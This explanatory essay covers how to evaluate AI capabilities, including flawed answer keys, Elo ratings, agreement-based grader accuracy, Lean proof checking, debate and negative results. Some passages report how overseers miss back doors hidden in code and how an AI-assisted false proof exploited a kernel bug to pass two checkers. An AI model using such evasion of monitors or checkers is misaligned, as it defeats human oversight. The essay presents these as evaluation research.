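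Errors in an answer key limit the score of a model that is always right. If all 15 of those references had led to wrong verdicts, a perfect model would have scored 25 out of 40, below a model that repeated GPT-4's mistakes. When a benchmark's errors are known, a score above this limit is a reason to suspect that the model has seen the key.

A key can also be correct but incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had two models answer general knowledge questions. People then judged 141 of the answers and found 115 right and 26 wrong. Exact match, which accepts only the wording in the key, rejected 48 of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. It put the models' accuracy at 48%, compared with 82% by human judgment. A looser rule, which accepted any answer that contained an answer from the key, rejected only 19 right answers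 but accepted two wrong ones.

The researchers compared more graders on a second sample, with answers from older systems such as ChatGPT. Their own grader, FactForm, has a model look up facts when an answer doesn't match the key. For graders that give partial marks, the figures below are the average marks wrongly withheld or awarded.

| Grader | Credit withheld from right answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
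|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Contains a reference answer | 28% | 6% |
| BEM, a model trained to spot equivalent answers | 15% | 40% |
| Model judge with only the key | 20% | 3% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% |

Exact match did worse here than in the first sample, probably because chatbots tend to answer in sentences. The model judge could recognize paraphrases, but it could only compare answers with the key, so it rejected right answers that the key left out. The key may have been out of date as well as incomplete. Keys like this one mostly cause right answers to be marked wrong. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers the data set had labelled incorrect were factually correct, while about 4% of those labelled correct were factually incorrect.

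These errors can affect decisions as well as scores. The study used the exact-match labels from its first set of questions to choose rules for how confident a model should be in its answers. Because the labels had marked so many right answers wrong, they favoured cautious rules. If a system gave only answers with at least 80% confidence, using the chosen rules instead of the model's own confidence ratings would have made it hold back 57 more right answers per 100, and only 8 more wrong ones. The effect was smaller on a second set of questions, where it could have been due to chance.

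Software tests have the same fault. They run a program and check what it does rather than comparing it with a model answer, so they should accept any program that works. But a test can require something that wasn't in the task description, such as the exact wording of an error message. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited some of the benchmark's tests and found that many rejected correct solutions. Each such rejection is a miss, and a more capable model may get more of them if it finds solutions the test's author didn't think of.

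Evaluators can look for mistakes in an answer key by rereading the questions where several strong models give the same "wrong" answer. Sometimes the models share a misconception, so a person who knows the subject has to decide whether the key is right. That person needs to read only the disputed questions, though, and can see the models' reasoning as well as the key's.

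## Ways for a weaker evaluator to measure a stronger performer

Settling a disputed answer requires knowledge of the subject, and a model may know more about it than anyone the evaluator can hire. In that case, the evaluator needs evidence that doesn't depend on understanding the performance. For example, chess arbiters record the results of players far stronger than themselves.

### Contests

An arbiter has to know the rules and recognise checkmate, but doesn't have to understand why a player moved a knight. The Elo system turns the results into ratings. If a player's rating is *D* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

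E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes by a multiple of their score minus their expected score. If the multiple is 20, a 200-point favourite gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

This is the Rasch model of exam questions, expressed in different units and with the opponent's strength in place of the question's difficulty. A stronger opponent is a harder test, so contests avoid one of the problems with benchmarks, which is that someone has to know how to write harder questions.

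A weak player still can't measure a champion's strength just by playing them. If the champion wins all ten games, their lead is probably at least 180 rating points, because a player with a smaller lead would win all ten less than one time in 20. But the same result would also fit a lead of 800. Opponents of intermediate strength solve this problem. If Ana scores 76% against Ben, and Ben scores 76% against Carla, Ana's rating should be about 400 points above Carla's even if they never play each other. This assumes that strength lies on a single scale, and it fails if Carla's style gives Ana particular trouble.

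Adding 500 points to every player's Elo rating wouldn't change any predictions, so a rating is meaningful only relative to the ratings of players connected by a chain of games. Players from distant eras are connected weakly or not at all, and ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* notes that Elo can't rank them reliably.

A contest also needs a winner whom a non-expert can identify. Some AI rankings ask users to vote for the better of two chatbot answers, then calculate ratings from the votes. The arithmetic is the same as in chess, but the voters decide who won, so the ratings measure what voters like. The same would be true of ratings calculated from the lay readers' comparisons of literary passages.

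### Records that already hold the answer

When performers can't compete with each other, an evaluator may still be able to check their answers against facts recorded for another purpose. This is Goldman's track-record evidence, and it can work even for an ability that no person has.

Radiologists widely believed that identifying a patient's race from a medical image was almost impossible. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to do it. The data included each patient's self-reported race, so the researchers could score the models without seeing the cues the models used.

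The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and the models also did well on data sets they hadn't trained on.

Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to slight movements by his questioner. Gichoya and colleagues looked for a similar cue that could explain how models predicted patients' race from medical images. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the images. The models still succeeded after the researchers removed information about bone density, and even after a filter made the anatomy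 unrecognizable to people. The researchers never identified what the models were using.

Later work makes the nature of the ability less clear. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalized poorly to other institutions. The experiments suggest that the models inferred race indirectly, from other characteristics that differ on average between racial groups. Models could be partly doing the same with X-rays, since Gichoya and colleagues could rule out only the explanations they thought of. However, ultrasound videos and X-rays contain different information, so the two results are compatible. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that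 models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

How much the model's method matters depends on the evaluator's purpose. A hospital worried that a diagnostic model might treat racial groups differently needs to know that the model can infer a patient's race, by whatever means. A biologist who wanted to know whether X-rays show a real anatomical difference between those groups would need to rule out indirect ways of inferring race.

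Evaluators also have to think of what to test before they can use records to check a model's answers. Other researchers had already shown that models could tell a patient's age and sex from medical images, which probably made race a more obvious thing to try.

### Can a weaker chess program rank world champions?

Without a contest or a record, the evaluator may have to use a judge that is weaker than the performers. In 2006, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the chess program Crafty to compare 14 world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. Crafty's rating was at most about 2620, below many of the champions' ratings. For each move a champion played in a world championship match, the researchers recorded how much lower Crafty scored it than its own choice. José Raúl Capablanca ranked first, with the smallest average difference.

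Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, compared using the chess program Crafty to rank champions to letting a tone-deaf judge choose the greatest composer. He pointed out that Crafty itself would come out as the best player of all, and much stronger programs would rank lower the less they played like it. He also gave examples of moves that Crafty misjudged. Against Nigel Short in 2001, Garry Kasparov played a crushing bishop move that wasn't among Crafty's top 20 choices, and Crafty marked it down by more than two pawns. Crafty also penalised a rook move by Bobby Fischer that, according to Riis, was the only clear way to win.

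Guid and Bratko replied to readers with similar doubts, and their reply appeared alongside Riis's review. It uses the same formula as the earlier model of people grading logic tests, with the program as the grader. Suppose the program finds the best move in 70% of positions, each position has ten equally tempting inferior moves, and the program and the players make their mistakes independently. Players who find 90%, 80% and 70% of the best moves then appear to find 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. These scores are far too low, as they were for the perfect logic tests, but they rank the players correctly.

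In this model, a judge can rank players if it does better than guessing and has enough data. To separate the 90% and 80% players by two standard errors, a perfect judge would need about 100 positions from each. One that finds 70% of the best moves would need about 430, and one that finds 20% about 8,300.

Riis's examples cast doubt on the independence assumption. A weak program's mistakes may be concentrated on the moves that distinguish a great player from a good one. Suppose the program gets nine positions in ten right but never finds the deep best move in the tenth, and everyone else who misses that move plays the same obvious move as the program.

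| | Deep moves found | Ordinary best moves found | True share of best moves | Share the program credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 80% | 85% | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Player B | 20% | 88% | 81.2% | 87.2% |

The program puts the better player second, and more data would only make the wrong order look more certain.

Researchers can check how much this matters by repeating the analysis with stronger evaluators. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) concluded that a stronger program or a deeper search would probably not reverse the order of players whose scores differed significantly. Guid and Bratko then tried three stronger programs in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. All three ranked Capablanca first, followed by a control group of other champions, then Max Euwe, then Steinitz. Crafty had produced the same order, even when it searched only two plies ahead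 (one move by each side).

Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov at every search depth, while the much stronger Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov above Karpov. Fischer also did significantly better with Rybka 3. Riis had argued that Crafty failed to understand Kasparov's and Fischer's moves, so he would have predicted both changes, though Karpov and Kasparov had similar scores and their reversal could be minor.

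A weaker program seems good enough to separate players who are far apart in strength, but not to rank the very best. The agreement among programs shows only that the ranking is stable, because all four search and evaluate positions in broadly similar ways and may share a bias toward Capablanca's style. Guid and Bratko warn that he tended to reach simpler positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid.

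### Accuracy from agreement

Comparing several imperfect judges can show whether a ranking is stable. Under strict conditions, it can also show how accurate each judge is, even when nobody knows any of the right answers.

Suppose two people answer the same yes-or-no questions with accuracies *p* and *q*, and one person's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

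A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Rearranging this gives

2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Each bracket on the right measures how far someone's accuracy is above chance, from 0 for someone who guesses at random to 1 for someone who is always right. One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, so two people aren't enough. Three people form three pairs, which give three equations, and the evaluator can solve them for all three accuracies.

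Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of questions, Ana and Carla on 66%, and Ben and Carla on 62%. Writing each figure as a decimal, doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two results that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. This equals (2 × Ana's accuracy − 1)², so the expression in brackets is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Carla. The evaluator can calculate these accuracies without being able to answer any of the questions.

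The equations have a second solution, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because three people who are usually wrong would agree just as often. To rule it out, the evaluator has to assume that the group does better than guessing.

Shared mistakes do much more damage. Suppose Ana is right 95% of the time, while Ben and Carla share a misconception that makes both wrong on 30% of the questions. On the rest, each is independently right 90% of the time. Ben and Carla now agree on 87.4% of questions, and Ana agrees with each of them on 61.7%.

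| | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 64% |
| Ben | 63% | 93% |
| Carla | 63% | 93% |

The method ranks the expert and the people who share a misconception in almost exactly the wrong order. An evaluator who trusted it would miss Ana's ability and wrongly conclude that the other two were capable. It would also have rated the eight students who shared the same wrong rule for the Wason task as excellent logicians.

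Questions that vary in difficulty cause a milder error. If three people all know the answer to half the questions and toss coins for the rest, each is right 75% of the time, but the formula gives 85%. The estimate is too high because the formula counts agreement that comes from easy questions as evidence of skill.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used a more flexible version of this idea to pool AI graders. A language model answers each question many times, and their system, Weaver, chooses the answer the pooled graders rate most likely to be right. The graders varied a lot in quality, so a plain average gave the bad ones too much influence. When the researchers knew all the right answers, they could weight the graders to beat the plain average by up to 11.2 percentage points, but weights learned from only 1%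 of the answers were much less accurate.

Weaver also uses the right answers for 1% of the data, sometimes just five to ten examples, mainly to estimate how often the model's answers are right. It works out the graders' accuracy from how often they agree with each other. Unlike the simple formula, it allows a grader to be better at recognising right answers than at catching wrong ones. It discards graders that seem too unreliable.

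Weaver chose correctly 87.7% of the time on average, using answers from Llama 3.3 70B and graders no larger than that model. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 86.7%. So a group of weak graders can find good answers that each of them would often miss, as long as the model has produced one.

Weaver still assumes that graders make mistakes independently, given whether an answer is correct. AI models trained on similar text probably share some mistakes. The benchmark results suggest that this wasn't a severe problem on those questions, but it could be worse on questions too hard for any of the graders, where they may all accept the same well-written wrong answer. Adding more graders wouldn't help if the new ones had the same weakness.

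### Proofs that a computer can check

An evaluator can sometimes check a mathematical proof without relying on anyone's opinion. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, a relatively small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The person running it doesn't have to understand the argument.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes two extreme cases. In September 2026, Anthropic's models produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It ran to some 13 million lines, which nobody could check by reading. In November, the AI company Axiom Math announced a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups. No human had fully understood the original proof, which took mathematicians tens of thousands of pages.

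In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an internal model in 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, far too many for specialists to assess quickly. The company withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on that manuscript's construction.

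About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Someone reading an ordinary proof quickly can miss a sign error, but a complete Lean proof that depended on one would fail to compile.

"Some Lean code" doesn't always include a proof of the main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and reports that for about 38, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI never said otherwise. Excluding those 38 leaves about 250, roughly a third of 722, which may be why Quanta Magazine says about a third of the results had formal proofs.

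Lean checks the statement it receives, so someone has to check that it is the intended one. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A beginner might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement would be false.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody could prove the false statement and the failure would prompt someone to look again. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made one in a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered statement replaced the exact sum with a subtraction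 that stops at zero, as subtraction of natural numbers does in Lean. Taking 20 away from 3 + 3 then leaves 0, as if 3 and 3 added up to 20, and the same pair satisfies the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. Six separate kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement was true, even though it was not Goldbach's conjecture.

Reading a statement is usually much easier than reading a proof, but it can still take a lot of work. Xena mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Lean's standard mathematical library. The statement of Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 crucial lines. In the blogger's view, the best evidence that those lines are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. That inference is reasonable, since a wrong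 definition would often make such a precise theorem false, but the Goldbach example shows that it isn't always safe.

An evaluator should also be clear about whether the written proof or only its formal translation has passed the check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. They report that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. If the Lean statement accurately expresses the theorem, the theorem is still proved, which is enough to show that the model can prove it. A reader who wants to rely on the written argument needs someone to check it separately.

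The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that exploited a missing check in the kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

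The false proof also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in another language, in an old version that had an unrelated bug. Two independent checkers would rarely make the same mistake by chance, but this proof was constructed so that the old nanoda would accept the part Lean didn't inspect. A capable system searching for proofs that pass may find the rare case where several checkers fail together, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a proof is correct than it would be if the only risk were ordinary mistakes.

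De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that by October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all. Claude had written one of the kernels, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's checking procedure but not faults in the software that runs it, so the developers made another version of the kernel in a different programming language.

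These are good defences, and the remaining risk of a kernel bug is probably much smaller than the risk of a misread statement. The larger limitation is that most abilities can't be tested with problems stated in Lean. Nobody can yet formally define what makes a research proposal promising or a patient's treatment wise.

### Judges with AI assistants

A computer that can't check a whole answer may still help a person find the part worth checking. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. Finding the errors required searching a vast literature, but checking one of them should take a mathematician much less work. De Moura reports that an OpenAI researcher used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, which the developers then fixed.

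An AI that looks for flaws in another model's answers can help a weak judge much more than a little. Suppose a judge working alone accepts 95% of right answers but rejects only 30% of wrong ones. A critic points out a real flaw in 80% of the wrong answers, and the judge confirms 90% of those flaws. The critic also invents a flaw in 40% of the right answers, and the judge believes a quarter of these. If the judge otherwise decides as before, it now rejects about 80% of wrong answers and accepts about 86% of right ones. By the formula for weak graders, the measured accuracy gap between two models would be about 66% of the true gap, up from 25%.

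The benefit depends on the judge being able to assess the criticisms. Without the critic, the judge's errors were mostly accepting wrong answers. If the judge believed the critic's invented flaws as often as the real ones, it would instead reject many right answers, and the share of right answers accepted would fall to 61%.

Debate is meant to give another model a reason to expose invented flaws. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. It works best when the debaters can narrow a large disagreement to a small one. Suppose two models disagree about the result of a 1,024-step calculation. The judge asks both for their result at the halfway point. If they agree there, the first disagreement is in the second half, and if they don't, it is in the first. The judge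 then repeats the question for that half, and after ten questions has only one step to check.

Debate has helped in experiments where the judge mainly lacked information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters had read. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for model judges. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine.

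A lack of information is easier to overcome than a lack of skill. A reader who hasn't seen a story can still understand a quotation from it, but someone who doesn't know the mathematics may not understand the disputed step. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat direct answering when judges lacked a text that the debaters had. When the judges had the same information as the debaters but were weaker models, the results were mixed.

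*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly oversight becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the overseer and a stronger model grows. The study gave models Elo ratings for several games in which one model tries to get something past another, and allowed for chains in which each model oversees a somewhat stronger one. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only about 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a back door hidden in code. These figures come from a statistical model fitted to simple games, so the percentages may not carry over to real evaluations. The difference between the two games is still plausible, because a debater has to present its case to the judge, while a back door has to go unnoticed.

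## How much confidence a negative result deserves

A model may fail every test for an ability and still have it. If the evaluator reports only "absent", readers can't tell whether the model failed a thorough test or a careless one. A probability would convey the difference, and others could later check whether the evaluator's confidence was justified.

### Not knowing, and saying so

The usual way to check probabilities is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 40% can expect a score of 0.24 from saying so, and 0.40 from saying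 0%.

*Calibration in Context* (2026) splits the average score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance, on 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on. Resolution is how far the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) calculates it as the squared difference between the event's frequency among cases with the same forecast and its overall frequency, averaged over all cases. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events.

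Suppose four evaluators assess the same 100 models for an ability that 40 of them have. The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

| Evaluator | Stated chance that the ability is present | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell, and says so | 40% for every model | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Can't tell, but is sure of absence | 5% for every model | 0.12 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Can partly tell | 70% for half, 10% for half | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
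| Can partly tell, but overstates it | 90% for half, 0% for half | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.175 |

The last two evaluators sort the models into the same two groups of 50. One group has 35 models with the ability, and the other has 5.

The first evaluator is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between models. The second knows just as little and scores much worse, entirely because of its false certainty. Knowledge still matters more than modesty here, since the evaluator who overstates a partial insight scores better than the one who admits to having none. But readers of the first evaluator's report can at least tell that they need to consult someone else.

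That evaluator also knew that 40% of the models had the ability. Someone testing a new kind of model has to guess that figure, so an honest evaluator with no insight can still be badly calibrated.

### What makes people too sure

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for several errors. *The End of Overconfidence*, Krueger and Heck's review of a book by the psychologist Don Moore, describes three that Moore and Paul Healy distinguished in 2008. Overestimation is thinking you got 15 questions right when you got 12. Overplacement is thinking you did better than other people when you didn't. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate, as when ranges meant to contain the truth 90% of the time contain it only half the time. An evaluator is overprecise if, after one quick test, they report a 95% chance that an ability is absent.

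Overestimation and overplacement often go in opposite directions, a pattern called the hard–easy effect. Suppose a class averages 90% on an easy quiz and 30% on a hard one. Students guess that they got 80% and 50%, and that their classmates got 75% and 60%. On the easy quiz they underestimate themselves by 10 points but think they beat their classmates by 5. On the hard quiz they overestimate themselves by 20 points but think they scored 10 points below their classmates.

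Krueger and Heck explain it by regression. People's guesses fall closer to the middle than the true scores do, and their guesses about others fall closer still, because they know less about other people. In a simulation of 5,000 people, those who overestimated themselves more also tended to overplace themselves more (a correlation of 0.25). When Krueger and Heck averaged the results of people with the same true score, the correlation was −0.98. So a claim that "people are overconfident" may depend on how hard the task was and how the researchers grouped the results.

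If evaluators' guesses about a model also fall towards the middle, they will underrate it on tasks where it is nearly perfect and overrate it on tasks where it nearly always fails, even if they have no prejudice about AI.

Practice with prompt feedback can improve calibration. People can learn by answering trivia questions, stating their confidence and then seeing the answers. Weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, are known for good calibration. Krueger and Heck report that people who learn to spread their probability over a range of possible values, as a histogram, become less overprecise. Feedback doesn't always eliminate overconfidence, as the chess players showed.

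Evaluators of AI probably get lopsided feedback. Customers soon complain if an evaluator wrongly reports that a model can do a job, but if the evaluator wrongly reports that it can't, people may not try, and the mistake can go unnoticed for years. An evaluator who learned only from the mistakes that came to light would become more and more cautious about reporting that a capability is present.

### A little knowledge

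Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, tested whether a little studying makes people overconfident. They gave 86 American undergraduates descriptions of imaginary patients, with four possible illnesses for each. One group had no preparation, a second studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes, and a third could consult the sheet throughout. The students chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 25% to 100%, then did both again after each of two further sets of symptoms.

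Overconfidence was average confidence minus average accuracy. These are the results once the students had seen all the symptoms:

| Group | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No sheet | 23 |
| Five minutes with the sheet | 37 |
| Sheet available throughout | 3 |

Over all three stages, the five-minute group was about 16 points more overconfident than the group with no sheet. About 9 of those points came from less accurate diagnoses and about 7 from higher confidence. McIntosh and colleagues had warned about measures of this kind, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge the warning.

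A second experiment, with the same students and new patients, gives clearer evidence about confidence. The groups' accuracy no longer differed detectably, but the five-minute group was still about 12 points more overconfident than the group with no sheet. This time the students could ask to see more symptoms. After their first diagnosis, the five-minute group did so in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups.

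The five-minute group was the same 27 people in both experiments, so the second isn't an independent replication. The third group didn't necessarily know more either, since its members could look things up. Still, the result fits the behavior of the eight students with the wrong Wason rule, who had just enough of an idea to stop doubting. A tester who has read a short guide to virology may be less likely to call a virologist than one who has read nothing on the subject.

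Evaluators who ask for help should be wary of choosing the most confident adviser. In *Do opinion leaders know more?*, Gabriel and Bitsch (2026) asked 2,022 Germans to judge nine statements about farming and say how sure they were. Those who said they influenced other people's opinions were more confident than the rest but no more accurate.

### What a failed test shows

Suppose an ability is present with probability *p* before the test, and the test would reveal a present ability with probability *s*. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability anyway is

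p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

For example, if 50 of 100 models have the ability, a test with an *s* of 0.9 finds 45 of them and misses 5. The 50 models without the ability also fail, so 55 models fail, and 5 of those, or 9%, have the ability. If *s* is 0.3, the test misses 35, so 85 models fail and 41% of them have the ability. A test that could never reveal the ability would leave the probability that a failing model has it at 50%, the same as before the test.

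The formula assumes that a model without the ability never passes. If some do pass by mistake (false alarms), a failure is slightly weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because fewer of the models without it fail. With an *s* of 0.5 and no false alarms, a model that fails still has a 33% chance of having the ability. If one in ten models without the ability passes by mistake, that chance rises to 36%.

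A test reveals an ability only if it covers the ability, the testers draw it out and the graders recognise it. Suppose the chance of covering it is 0.8, of eliciting it on a test that covers it 0.7, and of recognising it once the model has shown it 0.9. Then *s*, the chance that the test reveals an ability the model has, is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5. Even though each step usually succeeds, a model that had an even chance of having the ability before the test still has about a one-in-three chance after failing it.

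The product can't be higher than its lowest factor. If the tests have only a 0.3 chance of covering the ability, *s* can't exceed 0.3 even with perfect elicitation and grading. Better prompts therefore wouldn't let an evaluator report anything better than 41%.

An evaluator's ignorance can lower *s* by making a test narrower or a grader less reliable. It can also lead the evaluator to overrate *s*. Someone who believes that *s* is 0.9 when it is 0.5 will report a 9% chance that the ability is present, when the correct figure is 33%. Omissions are especially easy to overlook, as the Boggle players found, so coverage is probably the factor that evaluators overrate most.

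Evaluators can measure parts of *s*. They can plant an ability in a model and see whether their colleagues recover it, as in the password experiments, or mix answers known to be right into the set a grader marks. Coverage is harder to measure because it depends on abilities nobody has listed, though comparing two separately written lists gives a rough idea.

The starting probability matters as much as the test. With an *s* of 0.5, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 10% to 5%, or from 90% to 82%. So if a new model fails at something nearly every comparable model can do, the evaluator should suspect the test first.

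### No successes in *n* attempts

Testers often repeat a task many times, and if the model fails every time, they can put an upper limit on its success rate. If the model succeeds with probability *r* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *r*)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an *r* of roughly 3/*n*. After 30 failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 10%, and after 300, below about 1%.

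A 1% success rate may still matter, because someone who can make 100 attempts and see which one worked would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. The tester would need about 3,000 straight failures to rule out a rate of one in a thousand.

The 3/*n* limit applies only to the conditions of the test. Thousands more attempts with Meta's original hacking prompt would have measured GPT-4 Turbo's 2% result more exactly, but they would not have shown that it could reach 71% with Naptime. A low limit can therefore make a negative result look precise when the main uncertainty is about the prompt, which 3/*n* does not measure.

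The attempts also have to be a fair sample of the tasks that matter. If a tester runs ten hacking tasks 30 times each and sees no success, that is good evidence about those ten tasks, but the model might still solve an eleventh. The 300 runs are not 300 independent pieces of evidence about hacking in general.

### Where the starting probability comes from

The *p* in the formula is a forecast, and evaluators who set it too low will trust a negative result too much. Several studies have compared people's expectations of AI with what it could do.

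People often apply to AI the assumptions they use for other people. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed people whether someone had answered one question correctly, then asked what that implied about a different question. They collected nearly 19,000 such judgements. These inferences usually work for people, but they failed for language models of the time often enough that, when mistakes mattered a lot, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. Those models are now old, but people probably still make inferences about AI in the same way.

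Biologists and skilled forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match experts on one laboratory test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. Most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting virology experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

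This error mattered because the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI reached that level on the test. A virologist who trusted the 0.3% figure because AI seemed unlikely to reach that level before the 2030s would have relied on a forecast that was already out of date.

Forecasters in an older tournament also tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) answered questions about AI and other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the questions whose answers are now known. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts in the field had given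 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and much more carbon capture than the world had by 2024. But the four AI results all depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. A simple rule that extended existing trends did better than individual forecasters across all the questions, so trends are a sensible first source for *p*.

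People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom had worked on or studied AI and half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the best scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
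| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |

Some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they judged the benchmark by how hard it looked, and others because they thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. Scores on SWE-bench Verified may have fallen short of respondents' forecasts partly because some of its tests reject correct solutions. Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions explained the shortfall, because different models had together solved 87% of the problems. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports a similar overestimate, with a forecast of 85% by mid-2025 and a best score of 74.5%.

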